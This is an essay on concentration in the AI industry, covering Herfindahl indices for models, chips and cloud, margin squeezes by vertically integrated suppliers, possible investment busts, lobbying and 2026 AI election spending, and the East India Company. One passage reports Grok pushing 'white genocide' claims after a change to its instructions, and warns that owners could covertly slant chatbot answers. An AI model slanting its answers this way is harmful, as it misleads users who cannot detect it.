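Economists often summarise rivalry in a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Suppose four bakeries have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a town's trade. The index is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. If the two largest bakeries merged, the index would rise to 5,400, even though three bakeries would remain. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. That number is 3.3 before the merger and 1.9 after it. American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

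In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints, Akimitsu (2026) calculated the index for AI models in several ways. Based on each developer's releases of frontier models in 2025, the index was about 490, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. Based on usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, it was 1,149, equivalent to about nine. But when Akimitsu grouped releases by the developer's country, the index for 2026 was about 5,539.

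These figures are consistent. If ten developers each have a tenth of the market, the index by developer is 1,000. If five are American and five Chinese, the index by country is 5,000. A customer can still choose among ten firms, but two governments between them have authority over all ten.

The 2026 country figure covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American organisations released 68, which puts the index by country between 4,000 and 4,200. The increase since then may be partly due to chance, but the two countries dominated in both years.

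The index by releases also counts a model that almost nobody uses the same as one with a hundred million users. Measuring by business usage gives a very different result. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, the shares of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone contribute 2,049 points, which already puts that part of the market over the American threshold.

### Tokens, downloads, visits and revenue

It is hard to judge how competitive the AI industry is, partly because nobody has comparable data for the whole market. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examined revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic as possible measures. He concluded that where investigators cannot calculate reliable market shares, they have to study the effects of competition directly instead of first defining and measuring a market.

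A hospital might download an open model and use it to write a million letters a year on its own computers. That would add one download, no website visits, no marketplace tokens and possibly no revenue for the developer. The hospital would barely show up in any of these measures, even though it had replaced a product that another firm might have sold it.

Each measure also favours particular firms. Revenue favours developers with expensive models, while token counts favour those with cheap models that agents can run for hours. Web visits favour consumer chatbots, because customers who connect their own software to a developer's models need not visit its website. Such customers provide about 45 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo.

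*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) examined 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It found that the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply, while independent developers and Chinese companies had gained. This is good evidence of rivalry among open models, but the download data exclude closed models, and Google and OpenAI earn most of their AI revenue from sources other than open models.

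OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. If the 13.2 trillion weekly tokens from the leading American developers' closed models cost $5 per million on average, customers would spend about $3.4 billion a year on those models through OpenRouter. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. People who choose a marketplace built for switching are also probably quicker to switch than a bank that has spent a year connecting one developer's model to its records.

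### Chips and cloud computing

Competition is much weaker among some suppliers to AI developers. The figures in this table come from Akimitsu, except the index for AI chips, which is a minimum calculated from the leading firm's share.

| Market | Leading share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | 19% (largest developer) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
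| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Nvidia is the dominant seller of AI chips. It depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to join the processor and memory into a working unit. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A new chip designer competing with Nvidia could still have to wait for capacity at the same TSMC factory.

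The cloud market looks less concentrated, but the figure may understate its concentration. Akimitsu used revenue from cloud services in general, including websites and data storage, as a stand-in for computing capacity. A developer that needs a hundred thousand AI chips in one place has fewer suppliers to choose from than a shop that needs a website.

A supplier can put pressure on its customers by raising its price or withholding its product. A price rise does more harm when the product is a larger share of the customer's costs. If chips are 40 per cent of a developer's costs, a 10 per cent rise in their price raises those costs by about 4 per cent. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, makes up so little of the final cost that even tripling its price would hardly matter. But China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, so it could still do great damage by withholding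 it. Nvidia's customers have to worry about both price and supply.

The largest buyers of AI chips are trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Amazon and Google design their own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from both companies. Developers therefore have an alternative to Nvidia, but it comes from companies that already rent them data centres.

Very few firms can afford to build at this scale. The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion by the five largest American technology companies in 2025 and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Not all of this spending is for AI, but the forecast increase of $260 billion is more than twice the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

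### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to AI developers, own stakes in some of them and sell AI products themselves. Economists call it vertical integration when one company works at several stages of production. This can lower costs, since a firm that designs both the chip and the model can fit one to the other. It also gives the firm ways to weaken rivals that depend on it.

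A cloud company that competes with the developers who buy its compute can put them in a margin squeeze. Suppose it can supply the compute for a large job for $4 and charges an independent developer $6. The developer spends another $3 and sells the finished job for $10, making $1. The cloud company has its own model and the same $3 of other costs, so it can do the whole job for $7. If it charges customers $8.50, the independent developer, whose costs are $9, cannot match that price without losing money.

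The squeeze also costs the cloud company money, because it makes $1.50 on the job instead of the $2 it could have made by selling the compute to the developer. It gains only if it can charge more once the developer is gone, or if the customer is likely to buy other products from it. A cloud company that owns a stake in the developer has another reason not to squeeze it. The developer may also be able to rent compute elsewhere, as Anthropic does from four competing companies. The threat is most serious when compute is scarce everywhere or a contract ties the developer to one supplier.

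A supplier can also gain an advantage in ways less visible than price. It can give its own researchers the newest chips first, or include its AI in office software that customers already pay for. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, adds that it can learn from its customers' usage. A company that supplies AI can see which applications are growing fast and often has the staff to build a competing one, whereas a nineteenth-century railway could not easily tell which crops were most profitable and had little expertise in farming.

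*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then spent heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services. By February 2026, Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion. An ordinary investor would press a company to spend less on compute, but one that sells the compute profits from the spending. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud owners are therefore best placed to gain from the AI race. They can also bear losses that would ruin a start-up.

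Model developers can do the same to the firms that build on their models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, warn that a developer could charge competing applications more, or give them slower or worse service. Developers already compete with some of these firms in programming tools. *The Inference Bottleneck* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude Code has 54 per cent of the market for AI programming tools. Some competing tools, including Cursor, offer Anthropic's models to their users.

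### Who pays for the competition

An AI developer can make money on every customer and still lose money overall. Suppose its current models bring in $10 billion more than they cost to run, and it spends $15 billion developing the next one. The $5 billion loss is a sensible investment if the new model earns it back. But if a rival's model makes the new one obsolete in three months, investors have in effect paid for customers to have better AI.

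Anthropic spent about half of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026, which left $6 billion for salaries and everything else. The Information reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

*After the AI Crash*, a paper published by Vanderbilt University in March 2026, described the AI economy as trillions of dollars of investment based on tens of billions in revenue. Revenue has since passed $100 billion a year, which makes the comparison less stark, but developers have also promised to buy far more compute and would still owe their suppliers if investors stopped funding them.

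Two different situations would produce low prices and frequent changes of leader. Competition may last because no developer can keep an advantage for long, in which case models will sell for little more than they cost to run and improve. Or the industry may be in an early phase in which investors pay for many firms to compete, before most fail or sell to the survivors.

Grogan argues that competition will last because pre-training a large model no longer gives its developer a durable advantage. He points to DeepSeek's R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model at a reported cost of under $6 million. That figure is weak evidence because it covers the final training run of the model R1 was built on and leaves out the earlier research. In March 2026, Grogan also declared that the era of companies that pre-train large models was over, but the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic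 had more than tripled that year by August. He may still be right about profits, because competition can remove a firm's margin even if its sales triple.

### What a bust would do

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash in AI investment like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Independent developers would be unable to raise money but would still have to pay for compute. Companies with large profits from advertising, software or online shopping could then buy their models and hire their staff cheaply.

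American railways are the usual precedent for consolidation after a boom. They went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and Fortune (2026) puts railway spending at nearly 5 per cent of national output during the early 1870s peak. Kshirsagar notes that by the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Consolidation also followed the collapse of Samuel Insull's electricity empire in 1932 and the telecommunications bust after 2000.

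An AI bust might leave newcomers less to use than the railway and fibre-optic busts did. Railway track lasted for decades, and much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s is still in service. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, so a newcomer who bought a bankrupt firm's chips would soon be relying on outdated equipment. Only companies with a steady income from other businesses could keep replacing their chips.

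Short-lived chips also hurt the survivors, because their existing data centres would lose their advantage just as quickly. After the crash, a newcomer could buy current chips, perhaps at lower prices because demand had fallen, but few newcomers would have the money. Open-weight models are a better reason for optimism, and Kshirsagar treats them as the main one. Their parameters do not wear out, and other firms can keep running them after the original developer closes.

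The cloud companies would also lose some of their largest customers and much of the value of their stakes. Fortune observed in June 2026 that, until recently, investors had taken comfort that large technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of their profits. A company that is writing off its own data centres may be less willing to make acquisitions.

*After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) reported that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares had fallen by 40 per cent even as Chinese models gained a larger share of the world market. Investors evidently doubted that popularity would bring profits. It is too early to say whether the weaker Chinese developers will close or merge. By late November, American investors were nervous as well. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that two weeks of wild swings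 in share prices had people in Silicon Valley and the White House asking what effects a bust would have.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios that depend on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

| | Building a model needs little capital | Building a model needs a lot of capital |
|---|---|---|
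| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many firms make cheap models, as with medicines whose patents have expired | Brent Crude AI: models are alike, but only a few very large firms can produce them |
| **Models differ** | Specialized Frontiers: different firms lead in different fields, often thanks to their own data | Big AI: a few giants stay ahead, and each generation costs more |

Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the leading developers' present valuations. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios. Under Generic AI, a customer could therefore choose from dozens of models, all running on hardware from the same few companies.

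The Brent Crude case shows why low prices don't prove that a market is open. Two or three developers with nearly identical models might charge little more than cost and still be safe from any newcomer that lacks tens of billions of dollars. Customers would be well served as long as those developers kept competing, but nobody could easily replace a developer that left.

Several kinds of AI market may exist at once. For everyday tasks, the industry already looks much like Generic AI, since open models are cheap and follow closed ones within months. Frontier models require a lot of capital, and the amount is still rising. It is unclear whether the leading models will become interchangeable (Brent Crude AI) or remain different enough for customers to pay extra (Big AI).

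If the price premium for closed models shrinks as open models keep catching up, customers have come to see the two as substitutes. If customers instead keep paying several times as much per token for closed models, the leading developers have an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure.

Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, recommends tracking several signs of competition together, including entry, growth of new firms, changes of leader, switching and access to essential inputs. Their importance varies over time. Entry, for example, is weaker evidence of competition when investors will finance almost anybody, and much stronger evidence when money is scarce. If a funding crisis raised prices, competition would have outlasted the investors' subsidy if new developers then entered and pushed prices back down, but not if nobody entered.

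Worsening access to compute could be an early sign that competition is weakening. Independent developers can compete with a cloud company that supplies them with the same chips as its own researchers, at the same time and on similar terms. If they start to wait longer or pay more than the company's own teams, they may fall behind well before any of them disappears from the market-share figures.

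## How market dominance becomes political power

A cloud company that drives out the developers who depend on it gains customers and profit, but it can't make anyone obey it. It gains political power only if it can turn its money, or other people's dependence on it, into influence over the rules. Separation, the check that keeps private wealth and state power in different hands, usually fails gradually. A firm earns more than it needs to stay in business and finds that a change in the law would be worth more than the campaign for it would cost. If the campaign succeeds, the firm's position becomes safer and it has more to spend on the next one.

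### Why a few firms organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against much larger ones. Suppose a tariff would be worth $100 million a year to an industry, and a campaign for it costs $5 million. If the industry has four equal firms, each gains $25 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If it has 100 equal firms, each gains $1 million. None will pay for the campaign alone, and each would rather let the others pay, since it will benefit from the tariff whether or not it contributes. If the tariff costs 300 million customers a total of $150 million, each loses 50 cents, so hardly anyone will take the time to oppose it.

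Large groups can organise if they offer members something outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance or a professional qualification. But a merger solves the problem more simply, because the merged firm gets the whole benefit that its parts would have shared.

Competition also reduces what a political favour is worth. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, modelled an industry in which firms sell the same product at a price of:

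P = A + R − Q

Here Q is the industry's total output, A reflects the size of the market, and R is the amount by which a favourable rule, such as a tax on a competing product, raises the price customers will pay. Each unit costs 1 to make. If n firms each choose their own output, total industry profit is n(A + R − 1)²/(n + 1)². With A at 11, a rule that raises R from 0 to 2 has these effects:

| Number of firms | Industry profit before | Industry profit after | Gain to the industry | Gain to each firm |
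|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 32 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

Ten firms together gain only a third as much as a monopolist from the same rule, because they compete much of the benefit away, so each gains about a thirtieth as much. If the campaign costs 1, a monopolist would pay for it, and so would either firm in a market of two, but none of the ten would alone.

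### The Medici vicious circle

Market dominance can lead to what the economist Luigi Zingales called a "Medici vicious circle" in "Towards a Political Theory of the Firm" (2017). A firm uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to protect and increase its money. The term refers to the Medici, bankers whose money helped them control Florence in the fifteenth century.

The circle can weaken. Suppose a first favour adds $100 million to a firm's profit, and the firm spends some of that on politics to win a second favour worth $50 million. If each favour is worth half the one before, all the later ones together add only another $100 million. But if each is worth more than the last, the firm's power grows until a court, a newspaper or an equally rich opponent stops it. So Zingales thought that much depended on the media, the independence of judges and prosecutors, and the rules on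 campaign finance.

Political protection can also outlast the market advantage whose profits paid for it. Suppose a developer leads for five years because of its size, and then a cheaper way of training models lets small firms catch up. If the developer has meanwhile persuaded the government to require a licence that costs $200 million to obtain, most of those small firms still can't enter.

### Routes from wealth to influence

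Lobbyists try to influence people already in office, while campaign money helps decide who gets elected. Businesses paid for 87 per cent of American lobbying in 2019, according to figures that Cowgill and colleagues cite. Donations also seem to buy access. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Legislators and senior staff were available three to four times as often when the group said the attendees were donors. A meeting does not guarantee a legislator's vote, but it makes it easier for people to make their case.

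A firm can also influence what voters know. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in 2007 that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000, enough to decide a close election. A chatbot's owner can change its answers for every user at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed because the answers were strange. A slight slant would be much harder to detect, since each user sees only their own conversations.

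Firms also gain influence by hiring officials, and officials who hope for such a job may treat a possible future employer more leniently. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for an American senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their knowledge had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired a former Army Secretary two months after he resigned. Such a hire is legal and may bring only expertise, but expertise also gives a firm influence. A legislator who wants to regulate frontier models needs advice from people who understand them, and most of those people work for the developers.

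Governments may also favour a firm without being lobbied, because they need what it provides. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business because voters punish them when investment and employment fall. AI data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this boom, and he worried in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the boom ties the government's political interests to AI companies' financial ones.

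The dependence is more direct when a firm performs a function of the state. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had no comparable network, so a private businessman in effect made a military decision. A firm gains this kind of power over a government only if the government has no other good supplier, whereas anyone with enough money can hire lobbyists or buy a newspaper. When competition fails, this kind of power therefore grows more than the influence that money can buy.

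### Lobbying after mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested whether growing market power leads firms into politics. They matched companies registered with the American securities regulator to records of federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They treated merging firms as one unit before and after the merger, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not count as an increase. After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 per cent.

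A firm that expects a fight over regulation might both merge and lobby because of it, so Cowgill and colleagues used two methods to separate the effect of the merger. They compared firms' lobbying spending before and after mergers, allowing for slow-moving trends. They also compared firms that were more and less exposed to economy-wide waves of mergers. If the more exposed firms increase their lobbying most during a wave, a single firm's dispute with its regulator is unlikely to be the cause. The two methods gave similar results.

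The increase was larger when the merging firms were large or belonged to the same industry, as the theory predicts. Spending hardly rose before the merger, which suggests that firms were not lobbying to get it approved. Discussions on the companies' earnings calls suggest that they were not defending themselves against new political attacks either.

Mergers also brought some firms into politics for the first time. Only 8 per cent of the companies lobbied at the start of the period. The average merger raised the chance that a firm would set up its first in-house lobbying operation by about two percentage points, and firms that did so then lobbied in 87 per cent of the remaining half-years. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. The estimated increase was $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, but in some tests it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

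These are small sums for companies of this size, and the study measures what firms spend on influence, not the influence they gain. A 2023 study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, which Cowgill and colleagues cite, found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying. Both results could be right, because industries differ in many ways besides concentration. A heavily regulated industry, for example, may lobby a great deal however many firms it has. Following the same firms through a merger removes many of those differences.

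### Politicians on the payroll in Italy

*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2018) came closer to measuring what firms gain from political connections. It combined Italian records of firms, workers, patents and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. Many local politicians in Italy also have ordinary jobs, and the study counted a firm as connected if it employed at least one of them. On average, only 4.5 per cent of firms in an industry were connected, but these firms accounted for a third of employment.

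Market leaders employed more politicians per 100 white-collar staff than their closest competitors, and applied for fewer patents. Large firms often patent little for their size, so the low number of patents alone does not suggest that leaders were relying on politics instead of innovation. But firms that employed politicians added staff about three percentage points a year faster than similar firms, while their productivity grew more slowly. A firm that employed a high-ranking politician was about 24 per cent less likely to close in a given year, after allowing for its size and market share.

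In markets where the share of politically connected firms was ten percentage points higher, the yearly rate at which new firms entered was about 0.3 percentage points lower. This is a modest difference, since typical entry rates were between 5 and 9 per cent. The firms that did enter such markets were more likely to start with a politician on the staff.

Politicians may be drawn to firms that are already growing, so Akcigit and colleagues looked at very close local elections. Suppose one building firm employs a councillor whose party wins by 20 votes, and another employs a councillor whose party loses by 20. The two firms should be much alike before the election, and only one ends up with an ally in the majority, by chance. After these elections, firms connected to the winning side grew much more in size than firms connected to the losing side, but not in productivity.

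That is good evidence that political power itself helped the firms, but it concerns local politicians who issue permits. A national legislator has less to offer an individual builder. A connection can also be fairly harmless, since a firm that gets its permit in two months instead of two years may only be escaping a bad bureaucracy. Competition suffers because the firm's rivals still have to wait two years.

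### When political money buys little

American studies of campaign money have often found no return. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) asked why there was so little money in American politics when the government controls so much. If contributions reliably bought policy, companies would give far more. They reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress, and in roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) used close elections much as the Italian study did, and found no evidence that American companies gained in value when candidates they had supported won.

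Raquel Alexander and colleagues calculated in 2009 that 93 companies saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits. That campaign succeeded, so the figure leaves out money spent on lobbying that failed. Karam Kang (2016) included failures in her study of lobbying by American energy companies. She estimated that it barely changed the chance that a policy would pass, but more than repaid its cost because the policies were worth so much.

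Suppose a rule is worth $2 billion to a dominant firm, and lobbying raises the chance of getting it from 10 to 11 per cent. That increase is worth $20 million to the firm, although a study of how legislators vote could easily miss it. A firm with a tenth of the market might value the same increase at $2 million. Political spending can therefore be worthwhile for very large firms even if its average effect is weak, but a weak average effect counts against the idea that such firms can simply buy the laws they want.

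### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through two networks of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

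The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became more cautious. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest such effort, Leading the Future's committees spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that, by the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto or AI money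 had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The defeats don't prove the money was useless. It was a bad election for Republicans generally, and they might have lost by more without the money. Kalla and Broockman concluded in 2018, from 49 field experiments, that campaign contact and advertising have almost no average effect on whom people vote for in general elections. They found more effect in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party, so the networks had some reason to spend most of their money there.

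Super PACs also spend money on candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network and a model for the AI super PACs, reported a success rate of about 92 per cent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Funding a safe candidate does not change who sits in Congress, but it may buy goodwill, and a high success rate can make other legislators fear becoming targets. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Whether that money was well spent depends on how the winners vote from January 2027.

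Rivalry within the AI industry helped keep economic and political power separate in these elections. In New York, one part of the industry outspent the other by nearly two to one, but a single dominant developer would have faced no opponent with similar funds. However, the two networks disagreed about safety rules. Olson's reasoning suggests that they would find it easy to cooperate on matters where every developer gains, such as cheap electricity for data centres.

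### Present fortunes and Rockefeller's

The AI industry spent very little on the election compared with what its richest people could afford. Amodei calculated that John D. Rockefeller, the wealthiest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, had a fortune worth about 2 per cent of the country's annual output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk already had roughly $700 billion. He could have paid for all $79 million of AI election spending with about 0.01 per cent of his fortune. Amodei thinks some personal fortunes could reach well into the trillions of dollars if AI progresses as fast as he expects.

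In *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, the economist Paul Krugman cites Gabriel Zucman's finding that wealth at the very top is now much more concentrated than at the peak of Rockefeller's era. Krugman argues that today's fortunes have probably brought more political power too, noting that Musk controlled a significant part of the American government's operations in 2025. But Musk had that authority because the president gave it to him, and Musk left within months.

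A fortune's share of national output is only a rough guide to its owner's influence. It compares wealth built up over many years with one year's production, and it rises whenever share prices do. Musk holds most of his wealth as shares in his own companies, and he could not sell them quickly without lowering their price and weakening his control. Election spending also has diminishing returns, since a voter who has already seen an advertisement many times will probably not be moved by seeing it again. A very large fortune matters more when it pays for something that smaller ones can't, such as a social network or a fleet of satellites.

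In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He thought who ended up leading the companies was partly random, as Arthur's model would predict. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That would make them much less rich, but they could still control a company on which many others depend.

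### Carvalho's AI complex

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes three ways AI could disrupt politics. In the first, which Carvalho presents as unlikely but very bad, market concentration turns into political power through a process that starts with the government's own needs.

A government that fears falling behind China and badly needs economic growth exempts AI developers from rules on land, energy and data. It helps finance them and protects their models from spies. It may also favour a few developers over the rest, because competition would reduce the profits that fund research. Carvalho calls the resulting partnership "the AI complex". State support lets the favoured companies borrow more cheaply than others, so they buy energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI. They also gain power over firms they don't own. An insurer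 that has dismissed its claims staff and reorganised around AI has little choice but to pay if the leading developers all raise their prices.

Carvalho expects these companies to spend part of their wealth on lobbying, patronage and persuasion. They would also have two less familiar sources of influence. If AI replaces many workers, income tax revenue will fall as more people need support. The government will then have to rely on taxing the AI companies, which can ask for a say in how it spends the money. A developer could also punish opponents by cutting off their access to its models, or by secretly giving them a slightly worse model, which they would find hard to prove.

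Most of this requires that customers have no alternative supplier. Carvalho accepted that cheap AI would make the companies far less powerful, and thought this had become more likely after the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Since then, open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the leading models. Cutting off a customer would therefore do serious harm mainly when the customer needs a better model than its opponents have, as a bank does against cyber-criminals.

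Carvalho also gave reasons why the danger might return. Advanced AI may need enormous computing power after all, or the profits may go to a few companies that build popular applications on cheap models. A government might also restrict open models for fear of terrorists and hostile states, which would protect the leading developers from competition even if they had never lobbied for the restriction.

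### Resistance or absorption

American authorities showed in 2026 that they could still overrule AI companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. Carvalho had worried that developers might deny their opponents access to AI, but in this case the government cut off a developer's customers. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. These events suggest that wealth does not reliably produce political power, even for some of the richest companies in the world.

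But separation also requires that companies can resist the government, which is hard when they depend on officials' goodwill. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, nevertheless described the result in October as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that doesn't know what it must do to release a model has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

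In January, Amodei noticed that technology companies were reluctant to criticise the government. Many people had told him that Anthropic's criticism could lead to unfavourable treatment. He replied that the company's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out, but he wrote this five months before the Commerce Department's order. The order may have had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions, but neither the company nor the public can check this when officials keep their criteria secret.

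President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government may have obtained useful scrutiny without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But the agreement also gives a few very large companies a chance to influence their own obligations while smaller competitors are absent. If the commitments later became compulsory for every developer, they would add a fixed cost that burdens small developers most.

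The local votes are better evidence that separation is working, because no single official or company controlled them. No company can negotiate with the voters of forty towns the way a president can with six chief executives at one meeting. But towns have limited power, since they decide about land, water and electricity, not who may release a model, and a company that loses in one town can try another. States can do more, as New York did with its AI safety law.

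Leading the Future's proposal for a national law would take much of that power away from the states. It would spare developers from complying with as many as fifty sets of rules, which would especially help small developers. But a dominant company would also have fewer authorities to win over, and a president who wanted to control the industry would face fewer independent authorities.

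## Historical monopolies that gained political power, and those that did not

Some companies have gained political power far beyond lobbying. One raised an army and taxed more people than lived in Britain, and another dominated the politics of an American state for decades. Such cases show how a company can gain political power and who can take it away. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because historians write less about monopolies that never gained such power, such as those that sold office machines for fifty years and then lost their customers.

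### The East India Company

The English East India Company depended on the state for its monopoly of English trade with Asia, which a royal charter granted in 1600 and the government had to keep renewing. In the 1690s, when other merchants were competing for the trade, the Company paid heavily to keep its monopoly. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, describes a parliamentary inquiry that found £107,013 in such payments over six years. The Company paid £80,468 of this in 1693, the year the king granted a new charter. One intermediary had contracts worth £40,000 that paid only if the Company got its charter.

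The money preserved the Company's monopoly for five years. By 1698 war had emptied the treasury, and the rival merchants offered to lend the government £2 million. The Company offered only £700,000, and Parliament gave the rivals the monopoly. The old Company then bought 15 per cent of the new one's stock, and the two merged in 1709, lending the state another £1.2 million in return for an exclusive charter. The Company also lost to London's weavers, who blamed Indian cloth for their low wages. Some 5,000 of them marched on Parliament in January 1697 and then broke open the door of the Company's headquarters. In 1700 Parliament banned most imports of Asian silk and cotton for use in England.

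In India the Company could do little while the Mughal Empire was strong. It attacked the empire in 1686 with ten ships and six companies of infantry, and had to pay a fine to get its trading rights back. The empire began to break up after Emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company troops defeated the much larger army of Bengal's ruler, whose commander had made a secret deal with the Company. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

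In *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, Roy (2010) explains why the Company then outgrew the Indian states around it. Bengal was fertile and yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against about £33 in the lands of the Peshwa, a leading Maratha ruler, in 1800. Indian rulers often paid their commanders in land and tax rights, so each war left them with less income for the next one. The Company kept a regular army, and it sold the estates of landlords who did not pay their taxes. Its revenue rose from about £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853, and by 1808 it had 153,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Conquest had increasing returns for the Company because it could use the revenue from conquered land to pay for more soldiers and further conquests.

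People in Bengal could not buy from anyone else. In 1765 Robert Clive, the Company's leader there, set up a private monopoly in salt, betel nut and tobacco for about 60 of its senior employees. Robins reports that salt prices doubled and that Clive made £21,000 in the first year. The directors in London forbade the scheme, but Clive and his council ignored them for as long as they could. The directors had already complained that he was too "possessed with military ideas" to remember that he worked for merchants. Keynes hoped that making money would draw ambitious men away from ruling others, but in Bengal it gave them a reason to rule, since that was the quickest way to get rich.

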